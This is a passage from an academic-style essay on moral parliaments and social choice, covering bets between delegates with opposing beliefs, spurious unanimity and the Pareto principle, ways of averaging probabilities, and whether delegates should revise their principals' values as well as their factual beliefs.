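That conclusion assumes that people can only exchange what they already have. When they can also decide what to produce, news may increase the total available. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, each person can give up one unit of corn now to get two and a half later, but only in one of two possible future states, which they must choose in advance. They all choose the state in which corn would otherwise be scarce. If they learn in time that the other state is coming, they can switch and avoid wasting the investment. They must weigh this gain against the insurance they lose. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) describes the same trade-off in a model where public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder to share the risk. In some conditions the second effect is larger, and even free,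 precise information does more harm than good.

The pilot study of the drug-consumption rooms could have both effects at once. If the pilot is right nine times in ten, L and K would vote the same way after either result, so they lose nothing on the rooms by waiting for it. But suppose they also disagree about the library's opening hours, and each values winning that dispute at 10 and losing it at 0. A coin toss would give each an expected 5. L thinks the pilot has a 74% chance of reporting success, while K thinks it has a 66% chance of reporting failure. They could agree that L will decide the library's hours after a success and K after a failure. L then expects 7.4 and K expects 6.6. They can only make this deal before the result is in, because afterwards the delegate who would lose the library decision has no reason to accept it.

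### Agreeing before the evidence arrives

Delegates should therefore settle their bargain before new evidence arrives, and specify what they will do in each case. If they would reach one deal after seeing a red cake and another after seeing a green one, they can sign both today, each to apply only if its colour comes up. Committing early leaves open every result they could have reached by waiting, and adds deals that one side would refuse once it knew the answer. They can still use the evidence to make better choices, because the contract can include conditions such as "open the rooms only if the pilot succeeds".

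Delegates should usually share what they already know before signing a deal. If Alice has secretly looked inside the cake box, Bob shouldn't bet with her, and if he only suspects she has, he may refuse a deal that would have been good for both. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015), in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing*, find a similar benefit for countries that insure one another against falls in income. Better public information leaves the countries less risk to share, as Hirshleifer said, but it also reduces the problems caused by each country's private knowledge of its own prospects.

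In terms of the five steps of facts-only updating, the delegates would first pool the evidence they already have, then bargain over how to respond to evidence still to come, and update as it arrives. This keeps their terminal values fixed but moves the bargaining ahead of some of the learning.

Real delegates couldn't list every possible finding, so they would have to leave some matters for later. They would also need a way to hold the loser to the contract. Critch and Russell add the condition that principals must remain willing to uphold a contract after its bets have been settled. Bob may sign gladly and still object when he sees that the cake is red and he gets none. A city council would be harder to bind than a robot that can keep to its program, because the council can vote again next year.

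After committing, delegates may become too eager for evidence. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets wouldn't pay for the race alone, but several owners might pay for it together if each is convinced of having the fastest horse. Similarly, L and K might both vote for an expensive pilot because each expects to win the library as a result.

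### When a factual mistake costs a principal its voice

The most serious objection to the scheme is that a principal can lose most of its influence for being wrong about the facts. Once Bob has seen the red cake, he and Alice agree about its colour, but Bob still has only a tenth of the weight. If they started with equal weights because their values deserved equal consideration, Bob's mistake about the colour seems a poor reason to change those weights.

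Small mistakes also add up. Suppose Alice and Bob face a long series of separate questions, and on each one Alice gives a 60% chance to one answer and Bob gives it 40%. Alice's weight relative to Bob's is multiplied by 1.5 each time that answer is correct and divided by 1.5 each time it is not. If it is correct on sixty of the first hundred questions, her weight ends up more than 3,000 times his, even though he was only modestly wrong about the odds. And if Bob ever gives no chance to something that then happens, his weight falls to zero and can never recover.

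Bob would have agreed to this for a small gain. With a single cake whose colour depends on two of these questions, he and Alice could agree that she gets all of it if both answers favour her, he gets all of it if both favour him, and they halve it otherwise. Alice thinks she has a 36% chance of getting the whole cake, a 48% chance of getting half and a 16% chance of getting nothing, so she expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4. Bob expects the same. By their own estimates, each accepts a 16% risk of getting nothing to gain 0.4 over the even split.

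Bob knew the risk and took it, which is a fair reply when the bet is over cake. But in a moral parliament, the principals may care about others, such as animals or people not yet born. If Bob represents farm animals, they lose their protection because he forecast poorly, even though they never agreed to the bet. Agreement based on opposite beliefs, which economists call spurious unanimity, is also weaker support for a policy than it appears.

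### Deals made on old evidence

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd discusses a related worry about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Imaginary agents for the theories trade shares of the person's resources, as in the market that Kaczmarek and colleagues describe, and can also sign contracts about the person's later choices. The agents all use the person's own evidence about the world, so they don't bet against one another on matters of fact as Alice and Bob do. But new evidence may make a once-sensible contract look bad, and Lloyd asks whether it should still bind.

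In his example, someone has 100 units of a resource to spend now on goods G and H, and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later to spend on goods I and J. She has 50% credence in each of two theories. For each unit spent, they assign these values:

| Theory | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 | −16 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | −6 | 1 |

Without a deal, each agent buys its favourite good with its half of the resource, and they expect values of 0 and 100 respectively. The first agent wants to avoid the later purchase of J, so it offers to buy H now if the second will later buy some I in place of J. Under the contract that Lloyd's bargaining rule selects, the first 100 units all go to H now. If the second 100 units arrive, 75.21 go to I and 24.79 to J. Under this contract, the agents expect about 36 and 115, so both gain.

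Suppose the extra resources do arrive. Lloyd calls carrying out the contract the Obvious Response. He prefers the Nonobvious Response, which asks what the agents would have agreed at the start if they had known the extra resources were coming. The second agent would then have demanded better terms, and the split would have been 55.04 for I and 44.96 for J. Lloyd argues that the first theory shouldn't benefit from the person's earlier ignorance, and that she shouldn't be ruled by the "dead hand of her past evidence". He treats changes of moral opinion the same way, so if she has since lost most of her credence in the first theory, its old contracts shouldn't give it much influence.

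Within one person, this seems reasonable. The theories are devices for helping her decide, and nobody is cheated when she revises their imaginary contracts. But the revision would undermine the deal if the agents saw it coming. The first agent gives up its favourite good today for a promise about tomorrow. If it knew the promise would be cut to 55.04 units of I, it would expect about −33 from the deal and 0 without one, so it would refuse to sign. Lloyd avoids this by having the agents believe, each time he works out their bargain, that all contracts about later choices will be strictly enforced. Like the pretended lottery in Bostrom's parliament, this works only if the delegates don't know what will actually happen.

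If L and K knew that the city would rewrite their agreement about the library after the pilot, as real principals would find out, neither would have any reason to make it. The Nonobvious Response would cancel Alice and Bob's bet on the cake, since nobody who knew the colour would have accepted the losing side. That would protect Bob from his mistake. But it would also cancel their agreement to halve the cake after a coin toss, because a winner who had known the result would never have signed. In that case neither had made a mistake, and both had wanted the insurance.

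A parliament of people could enforce agreements that share a risk whose odds everyone accepts, but limit how much influence a principal can lose through bets on disputed facts. If Alice and Bob were each guaranteed at least 40% of the weight, the robot would always halve the cake. By their own estimates, this protection would leave each of them worse off by 7 on the original bet and by 0.4 on the bet that depended on two questions.

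## When delegates agree for opposite factual reasons

Guaranteeing Alice and Bob a minimum share of influence would cancel a bet they both want. This would break the *Pareto principle*, the rule that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. Economists seldom question this rule, and anyone who overrules two people who agree should have a good reason. The proposed reason is that Alice and Bob agree only because they hold opposite beliefs about the cake.

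### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who have arranged to fight a duel at dawn. The loser will die, and either man can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Even at 85%, fighting has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer it to calling off the duel.

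The two men would not both choose to fight if they agreed on the odds. Each needs a better than five-in-six chance of winning, which would leave the other with less than one in six. Whoever wins, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5, for a total of −4. The men disagree about both who should win and who will win, and together these disagreements lead both to prefer the duel. The Pareto principle still requires society to rank the duel above no duel.

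Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. His example is a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a neighbour that is modernising fast. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough goods and people to end it. The others want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree, and they all do. Mongin holds that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

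Mongin argues that a preference alone doesn't give anyone else a reason to act. Someone can't claim more public money for libraries just by saying they like books. An outside observer therefore has to look at people's reasons, and here the reasons conflict. The observer would need a further rule to choose between them, which the Pareto principle doesn't provide. Mongin concludes only that the unanimous preference leaves open whether the bridge is a mistake.

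Such agreements are easy to produce. Suppose one person prefers outcome c to outcome d and thinks rain is more likely than not, while another prefers d to c and thinks rain is unlikely. Both will prefer "c if it rains, d if it doesn't" to the reverse. Mongin shows that in Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if people differ at all in their probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many such agreements. Delegates who can propose new motions, as they can in Bostrom's parliament, would easily find some.

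Mongin extends his objection to cases where everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose both groups know that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. "Cynics" want the first result and put up with the second, while "sentimentalists" want the second and put up with the first. He thinks an observer still shouldn't endorse the bridge merely because both groups favour it. This is hard to accept for a moral parliament, which exists to find options that delegates can support for different reasons. Unlike the duellists, at least one of whom has badly misjudged his chances, neither group has made a mistake or will be surprised by what the bridge does.

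### Why one council can't respect every agreement

A council might combine its delegates' probabilities into one p and their utilities into one u, then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in 1995 proved that, in general, no way of doing this respects every unanimous preference.

The two delegates who disagreed about drug-consumption rooms show why. L thinks the pilot study has a 74% chance of reporting success, and K thinks the chance is 34%. Suppose L also wants a cycle lane, which K doesn't care about, and K wants the church bells restored, which L doesn't care about.

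1. L prefers having the lane and K has no objection, so the council should want the lane. By the same reasoning, it should want the bells.
2. L would rather have the lane built only if the pilot succeeds than only if it fails. K doesn't mind, so the council should agree with L. It can do so only if it thinks success is more likely than failure.
3. K would rather have the bells restored only if the pilot fails than only if it succeeds. L doesn't mind, so the council should agree with K. It can do so only if it thinks failure is more likely than success.
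4. The council can't think both.

This argument uses the strong form of the Pareto principle, in which one delegate's preference decides the council's if everyone else is indifferent. Under the weak form, which applies only when everyone has a definite preference, the council can avoid the problem, but only by adopting one delegate's probabilities or one delegate's utilities and ignoring the others'. The problem also disappears if the delegates start with the same probabilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

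At least one requirement therefore has to be dropped or weakened. Critch and Russell's robot satisfies the Pareto principle but has no single probability of its own. According to Mongin, most writers would rather keep the council's reasoning consistent and drop the principle, at least in its full form.

### Which agreements to keep

Gilboa and colleagues limit the principle to options for which everyone gives the same probability to each possible outcome. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, if everyone is indifferent between two such options, society should be too. The duel falls outside the condition because the men disagree about who will probably die.

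They prove that a society meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The part about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. The part about probabilities is more surprising, because the condition doesn't specify what society should believe when people disagree. The proof begins with an event that everyone thinks has a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if it doesn't, and getting y if it happens and x if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to events whose probabilities people disagree about, and shows that society's probabilities must be a weighted average of its members'.

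The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, adds conditions, including equal treatment of everybody, that leave only one rule. This rule takes the simple average of people's probabilities, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds them up. For the duellists, winning counts as 1, no duel as 5/6 and losing as 0. The average of their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning, so the duel scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and calling it off scores about 1.67.

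The restricted condition leaves out many harmless agreements, because people who want to do business together rarely agree on the exact odds. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test that includes more of them. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if some single probability, which none of them has to hold, would also lead them all to prefer it.

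In one example, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether the price of oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds, and Bill thinks it is one third. In another, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million invested if it fails. She is 90% sure it will succeed but won't risk her own money. Barry gives it only a 30% chance, but he is willing to put up the million in return for half the profit. The table also includes the duel and the deal between L and K over the library's hours.

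| Agreement | One party gains if | The other gains if | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | First man's chance of winning is above 5/6 | First man's chance is below 1/6 | No |
| Oil bet | Chance of a price above $100 is over 1/2 | That chance is under 1/2 | No |
| Start-up | Success is possible at all | Chance of success is above 1/6 | Yes |
| Library deal | Chance of a successful pilot is over 1/2 | That chance is under 1/2 | No |

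Agnes and Barry disagree about the company as sharply as Ann and Bill do about oil, but their deal doesn't depend on the disagreement, because it would suit them both at her estimate, his, or anything in between. The agreement to halve the cake whichever way a fair coin lands also passes, because both parties want the insurance at the coin's true odds.

A pure bet can never pass. It only moves money between parties whose starting amounts don't depend on the event. Since none of them enjoys risk for its own sake, each would want the bet only if they expected to end up with more money than they started with. Under a shared probability, they can't all expect more, because the bet doesn't change the total.

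A regulator, or the clerk of a parliament, could run the test knowing only the parties' utilities, not their beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues show that a shared probability exists exactly when, for every weighting of the parties, some outcome raises the weighted sum of their utilities. The duel fails at equal weights, because the sum falls to −4 whoever wins.

But the result can depend on which possibilities the clerk lists. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart each have two units of income, which they can put into a joint project. The project pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in one situation, the reverse in another, and 4 to each of them in a third. Abigail is certain of the first situation and Bart of the second, so both want to invest, though both rule out the third. The project still passes, because if all three were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, more than the two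 units invested. The duellists' seconds could likewise get the duel through by adding a scenario in which both men miss and win great honour.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, whose work Gilboa and colleagues discuss, allow only probabilities that are averages of the parties' own. This would close the loophole, since no average of Abigail's and Bart's beliefs gives the third situation any chance. Gilboa and colleagues prefer the looser test because when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and possibly all. That is a fair point about beliefs, but in a parliament the looser test would reward delegates for inventing scenarios.

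### Averaging probabilities

The common-probability version of facts-only updating needs a way to combine several estimates into one. *Arithmetic* averaging adds the delegates' probabilities for each possibility and divides by the number of delegates. *Geometric* averaging multiplies them, takes the root (the square root for two delegates), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Either method can weight some delegates more than others.

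The two methods differ in how they combine with Bayes' rule. L's and K's original estimates for the drug-consumption rooms were 80% and 30%. Suppose a pilot has a 70% chance of giving the right result, and it indicates success. The council could average the delegates' estimates and then update on the pilot, or let the delegates update separately and then average.

| Method | Average, then update | Update, then average |
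|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.0% | 70.2% |
| Geometric | 75.3% | 75.3% |

K votes for the rooms at anything above 73.3%, so whoever schedules the averaging decides K's vote if the averaging is arithmetic. Geometric averaging avoids this because it gives the same result in any order.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, doubts that the order of averaging and updating should always be irrelevant. In his example, Alice gives a 90% chance to no disease outbreak, 10% to a mild one and none to a severe one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these updated opinions, and trusts both people equally, will give mild and severe 50% each. But someone who also heard the original opinions knows that Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely, and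 has reason to trust her less. Averaging the original opinions arithmetically and then updating gives a mild outbreak only 9%. Geometric averaging gives no answer, because for each possibility either Alice or Bob started at zero. Yang also proves that if the order must never matter, and the council must respect its experts' shared judgments in two natural ways, it has to adopt one expert's beliefs outright.

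Both kinds of averaging can also go wrong when delegates know different things. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe this problem, which Mongin and Pivato named *complementary ignorance*. In their example, everyone gives one event a probability of 3/4 and a second event 1/4, yet any two of them could combine their information and work out that the second event is certain.

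Suppose fish are dying in the city's river, and the cause must be pesticide, sewage or disease. L has test results that rule out sewage, and K has results that rule out pesticide.

| Cause | L | K | Arithmetic average | Geometric average | Both sets of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide | 75% | 0% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sewage | 0% | 75% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Disease | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

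Both delegates want to save the fish, and both give pollution a 75% chance of being the cause, so both vote to clean up the river instead of treating the fish. They have the same values and agree on each option's chance of working, so the restricted Pareto condition requires the council to go along with them. The council would then pay for a clean-up that saves no fish. The delegates agree for opposite factual reasons here too, but their values play no part in it.

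Geometric averaging gives the right answer in this case because a zero from any delegate rules a possibility out. That helps when the zero comes from a reliable test, but if K had ruled out pesticide only because K's principal owns a pesticide factory, the same rule would let that prejudice override everyone else's evidence. The answer also depends on how the council divides up the possibilities. If it asks only about "pollution" and "disease", both delegates give 75% to pollution and 25% to disease, and the geometric average for disease is again 25%.

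Talking can help people correct a shared mistake that averaging would preserve. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, counting zero as even. A person who has drawn a white ball will say no, because the other ball was probably black. If both say no, an observer who knows the setup can tell that both drew white, so the number is certainly even, but averaging their answers would still give "no". If the two people hear each other's answers, they can make the same inference as the observer and correct themselves.

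This supports having delegates pool their evidence first, as facts-only updating does. In the river case, L and K have no disagreement left to average once they have exchanged test results. A council that averages without this exchange may lose information that its delegates hold.

Pivato and Tchouante also object to settling beliefs and values with a single theorem, as the restricted Pareto condition does. They argue that pooling beliefs is a question about evidence, while weighing people's utilities is an ethical question. They apply a Pareto condition only to gambles like the spin of a roulette wheel, where people with very different beliefs end up with nearly the same odds. This is enough to make society's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and it doesn't restrict what society believes. A parliament could therefore decide how much weight to give each principal's values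 separately from how to pool factual beliefs.

### Sharing a range of probabilities

Experts who distrust single probability estimates might instead give every delegate the same range, such as "between 20% and 80%". Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that spurious unanimity can persist even when delegates share a range. In their model, a person judges one policy at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every probability in the range. Otherwise, the person may have to reserve judgment.

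In one example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them 0. If international affairs turn out one way, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and if they turn out the other way, it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both put the chance of the first outcome, p, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann expects 100p − 70 from the reform, which is +10 at p = 0.8 but −50 at p = 0.2. Bob expects 30 − 100p, which is +10 at p = 0.2 but −50 at p = 0.8. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform.

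Ann hesitates because p might be high, and Bob because it might be low. But the politicians' utilities from the reform add up to −40 however things turn out, so a society that gave them equal weight would clearly prefer the status quo. That preference would break a rule that seems reasonable: if nobody judges one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. Kurata and Nakamura state this rule as a counterpart of the Pareto principle. They prove that when people's tastes differ enough, a society that follows it must let one person's tastes decide everything, unless everyone whose tastes count has the same single probability.

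The ordinary Pareto principle is easier to satisfy here. Kurata and Nakamura cite an earlier result by Danan and colleagues that a society can follow it and still give weight to everybody's tastes, as long as everyone's ranges share at least one probability. The trouble comes from treating a shared failure to decide as a shared judgment. To avoid it, Kurata and Nakamura apply their rule only where people rank the outcomes at stake the same way. Society must then take every combination of its members' estimates into account. If Ann's range were 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's were 0.2 to 0.3, society's range would have to include some figure between 0.3 and 0.6.

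*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, a later paper by Kurata and Nakamura (2026), studies people who know the odds but are unsure of their own tastes. There the same rule requires only that, for each combination of utility functions people might have, society take into account some weighted sum of them. It doesn't force society to adopt one person's tastes. A parliament could therefore respect its delegates' hesitation more safely when they are unsure of their values than when they are unsure of the facts.

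### Overruling everyone

Using a common probability can make a delegate refuse a deal that both delegates want by their own estimates. In the library deal, the arithmetic average of their estimates gives the pilot a 54% chance of success, so L would expect 5.4 from the deal and K 4.6. K would refuse, because K could expect 5 from a coin toss. The council has to choose a way of averaging, which both delegates might reject, and then use the result to stop a deal they both voted for.

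The shared-evidence version needs no such average, but it also allows spurious agreements. The duellists would still go ahead if they had studied each other's shooting records and each still thought himself the better shot. A parliament could add the no-betting test to this version. It would then have to overrule its delegates only when no probability could justify their agreement, and it wouldn't have to say which probability was right. But it would need a fixed list of possibilities to keep out the convenient scenarios.

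Defenders of betting reply that if both parties expect to gain, nobody else has grounds to interfere. Gilboa and colleagues describe this as the usual view in economics, where a trade that everyone involved prefers is considered obviously good. They also concede that they know of no objective way to measure the chance of oil passing $100 a barrel, which strengthens the defenders' case. Ann and Bill can't both be right, but a regulator who stops their bet may know no more about oil than they do.

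The critics of spurious unanimity don't entirely reject this reply. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say they are arguing only against society using the men's agreement to justify the duel, not against the duel taking place. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that a people may decide matters for itself. The bridge-builders' unanimous vote could give the organisation permission to build, even though it is poor evidence that the bridge would do any good.

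Whether a parliament should allow bets therefore depends on whether a vote by its delegates counts as consent by their principals. Ann and Bill risk their own dollars, but a delegate is more like the manager of a pension fund. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think the case for restricting bets is especially strong for institutions that handle other people's money. They would be troubled if two retirement funds made a trade that failed their test, because employees could lose their life savings.

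A principal who wants to bet could say so when the parliament records the principal's values, and the delegate could then sign the library deal without misgivings. A delegate for farm animals or people not yet born can't ask them whether they want to bet.

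## The case for revising values as well as facts

Facts-only updating and bargaining on existing beliefs differ over which probabilities a delegate should use, but both leave its terminal values alone. Some philosophers think those values should be open to revision too. Yudkowsky discusses a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks must tell an extremely capable AI what to pursue, and they ask for glorious deaths in battle. Better information about medicine or astronomy might not change their minds, and a delegate with fixed values would then keep arranging battles as long as it held its seat. Under the third rule, the delegate could drop the request if argument or reflection would have led the Greeks to drop it.

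### What an informed adviser would want

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational only if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they could affect what the person wants.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear drinks, so clear drinks are good for him. Philosophers call theories like Brandt's and Railton's *full-information accounts* of a person's good.

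Railton has the informed self give advice because what it wants for itself may be of no use to anyone else. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the showing times would be good for them, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and so has no desire to look them up.

Up to this point, a delegate that updates only on facts could help Lonnie just as well, since he wants to feel better and is wrong about what will help. But in Railton's story he then tries soda and mineral water, feels better each time, and eventually develops a liking for such drinks and an aversion to milk when he feels unwell. On one reading, a means has become an end, and the change has served him well. A delegate whose terminal values were fixed at the start of the trip would not reflect that change.

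Brandt's test can also change what people want without giving them new information. Someone may know how many people die of overdoses each year and still want drug-consumption rooms much more after picturing one of those deaths. Their probabilities haven't changed, but Brandt would treat the stronger desire as the better-informed one.

### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

In the 2004 version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky asks what people would want under four main conditions, and only the first is purely factual.

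| Condition | Illustration | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond | Factual beliefs |
| Thinking faster | After another week's thought, someone finds a simpler way to get a banana | Instrumental values, perhaps terminal ones |
| Being more the people we wish we were | Fred loses the hatred he wishes he didn't feel | Terminal values |
| Having grown up further together | People develop in company, not alone in a padded cell | Beliefs and terminal values |

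The banana seeker only needs time to work out what follows from what they already know, and a facts-only delegate could allow that. The case is less clear when the extra time goes on moral arguments. In one of Yudkowsky's later examples, somebody wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations changes their mind. The talk corrected a belief about means if they wanted revenge in order to deter future crimes, but it changed one of their values if they wanted revenge for its own sake.

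The third condition goes beyond facts. Fred plans to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the plan by saying that Steve hurts people. Yet Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would work out what Fred would want if he hated less, and concludes that Fred would then be horrified by the plan. A facts-only delegate could record Fred's hope as another terminal value, but it would then have to weigh the hope against the hatred, whereas Yudkowsky allows the hope to change the hatred.

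### Finding out what an end involves

The philosopher John Dewey doubted that people have fixed ends for a delegate to record. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retells Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and from then on people burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey thought it absurd to value the pork without considering what they had to destroy to get it. He believed people should treat an end as a provisional guide to action and revise it as they learn what pursuing it involves.

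Facts-only updating can handle the villagers' case. They value their houses as well as their dinner, so they will stop burning the houses down once they learn about ovens. Dewey's view is a more serious challenge when people haven't yet formed the values to be recorded. Before having a child, for example, people can't say how much they will come to care about that child compared with sleep, money or their work. The first step of the facts-only procedure is to record a complete utility function, and people may not have one that covers these matters.

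Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a way to revise ends without trying them out. You compare your general principles with your judgments about particular cases. Where they conflict, you give up whichever seems less secure, and you continue until the two agree. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes his own target as the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species laid on top of one another.

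Suppose that delegate K represents Ruth, who takes 6 points off any plan for drug-consumption rooms because she objects to officials tolerating drug use. A neighbour points out that Ruth has never minded the city licensing bars. She already knew about the bars, but now she has to oppose them too, find a relevant difference, or admit that official toleration bothers her less than she thought. If she admits this and halves her objection, K's score for the rooms becomes 15p − 8, where p is the probability that they cut deaths. At p = 0.6, the score rises from −2 to +1, and K's vote changes without any new information about the rooms.

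Under facts-only updating, K should ignore the neighbour. That seems a poor way to serve Ruth, who has noticed a real conflict among her own views. But she could have removed the conflict just as well by turning against bars, so K can't decide which way to vote on consistency alone.

### Paying to learn about morality

If moral judgments are beliefs, the case for revision is more direct. Someone who thinks a hen's suffering matters may then be right or wrong, and refusing to reconsider means ignoring evidence. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call something *moral information* if acquiring it ought to change how confident you are in at least one fundamental moral claim. It might be an argument, an intuition or an experience. They also argue that philosophers who deny that moral judgments are beliefs have great difficulty explaining how anyone can be morally uncertain.

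To show what such information could be worth, they imagine the leader of a foundation with $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would use it to provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. Campaigns for cage-free eggs would use it to improve the lives of 380 million hens for about a year each. The leader is 99% sure that improving the hens' lives has no moral value. She sees a 1% chance that each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, which would make the campaigns worth 3.8 million healthy human years. The campaigns' expected value is therefore 38,000 healthy human years, less than the malaria charity's 100,000, so she should choose the malaria charity.

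If she could first learn for certain whether the hens matter, she would have a 1% chance of switching to a grant worth 3.7 million years more. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, and she should be willing to spend about 27% of a fixed budget to get it. Real inquiry is less reliable, and its value falls quickly as reliability drops.

| How often the weight of philosophical opinion is right | Share of the budget worth spending on it |
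|---|---|
| Always | 27% |
| 90% of the time | 18.5% |
| 75% of the time | 2.9% |
| 70% of the time | Nothing |

At 70% reliability, even a finding in favour of the hens would raise her confidence only to 2.3%, and she would still fund malaria work. The argument for moral inquiry therefore depends on how reliable the inquiry is, which is hard to measure. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest looking at how often past study has changed your mind for good reasons. They concede that people may overreact to new moral arguments, though they think self-interest and conformity also make people cling to old views.

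### The button nobody wants to press

A parliament with fixed delegates would have trouble acting on this advice. One argument from online discussions of the parliamentary model involves a button that moves seats from some delegates to others. Pressing it represents moral inquiry. If the seats match your present confidence in each view, no delegate can expect to gain seats, because you can't expect your own confidence to move in a particular direction. So the delegates have no reason to give anything up to press the button, although you may have excellent reason to.

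The foundation's figures illustrate the problem. Suppose ninety-nine delegates represent the view that only humans matter and one represents the view that hens matter as well. A lottery decides the grant, with chances in proportion to seats, and learning the truth about hens would cost 10% of the budget. Averaged over the possible findings, each side's chance of winning stays the same, but the winner has 10% less to spend, so all hundred delegates vote against the inquiry. The leader, however, would expect 123,300 human years from paying for the inquiry and 100,000 from going ahead without it.

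An ordinary majority vote doesn't help. The hen delegate has nothing to lose and would welcome the inquiry. The other ninety-nine delegates already control the whole budget, so an inquiry could only reduce their control, and they would reject it even if it were free.

The proposed repair is to have each delegate predict the results of moral inquiry as if its own values were correct. One participant worried that this amounts to deciding the conclusion first. But the delegates would make their predictions before the inquiry and have to accept whatever it found, so they couldn't claim that every result supported their values.

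The repair gives exactly the right answer when the views are evenly matched. Suppose two views have fifty seats each, and each side's delegates value their own favourite grant at 100 and the other side's at 0. A delegate expects 50 from the lottery, but 100 from an inquiry that is certain to find the truth, because it assumes the inquiry will vindicate its view. It would therefore pay up to half the budget for the inquiry. The person whose parliament it is should pay up to the same amount, because they expect 50 from either grant now and 100 after learning which view is right.

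The repair works much less well when seats are divided very unevenly. The human-only delegates in the foundation's parliament expect an infallible inquiry to raise their chance of winning from 99% to 100%, so they would pay at most 1% of the budget for it. The hen delegate expects its chance to rise from 1% to 100% and would pay about 96%. The correct limit is 27%, but the ninety-nine delegates who want to pay far too little have nearly all the votes. The hen delegate could offer them support on other matters, but with one seat in a hundred, it has little support to offer.

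A clerk could get close to the right answer by weighting each delegate's expected gain by the credence in that delegate's view, then adding the results. This gives 37,620 human years, slightly more than 37,000 because the lottery is a worse starting point than choosing the malaria charity. But adding the gains requires a common scale for rival moral views. The example stipulates one, even though the parliament was supposed to work without it.

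The repair also makes less sense when the delegates represent people. Ruth's seat doesn't depend on how likely she is to be right about drugs, so she can't lose it through a study of ethics. But inquiry might change her values. If K must pursue her present values whatever happens, K has a reason to keep her away from the neighbour, since she might ask for a different delegate if she changed her mind. Assuming that her present values are correct would remove that reason, because K would then expect the conversation to confirm them. But Ruth may simply mind, without thinking that her objection is the sort of thing that could be correct.

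### No agreed place to stop

If a delegate may revise its principal's values, someone has to decide how far the revision should go. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable. He argues that people can judge some kinds of life only by living them, and that living one may leave them unable to judge another fairly. An adviser who tried every life in turn would carry attitudes from earlier lives into later ones. Sobel therefore considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a new point of view may be very different from living it, and the adviser might go mad in the process.

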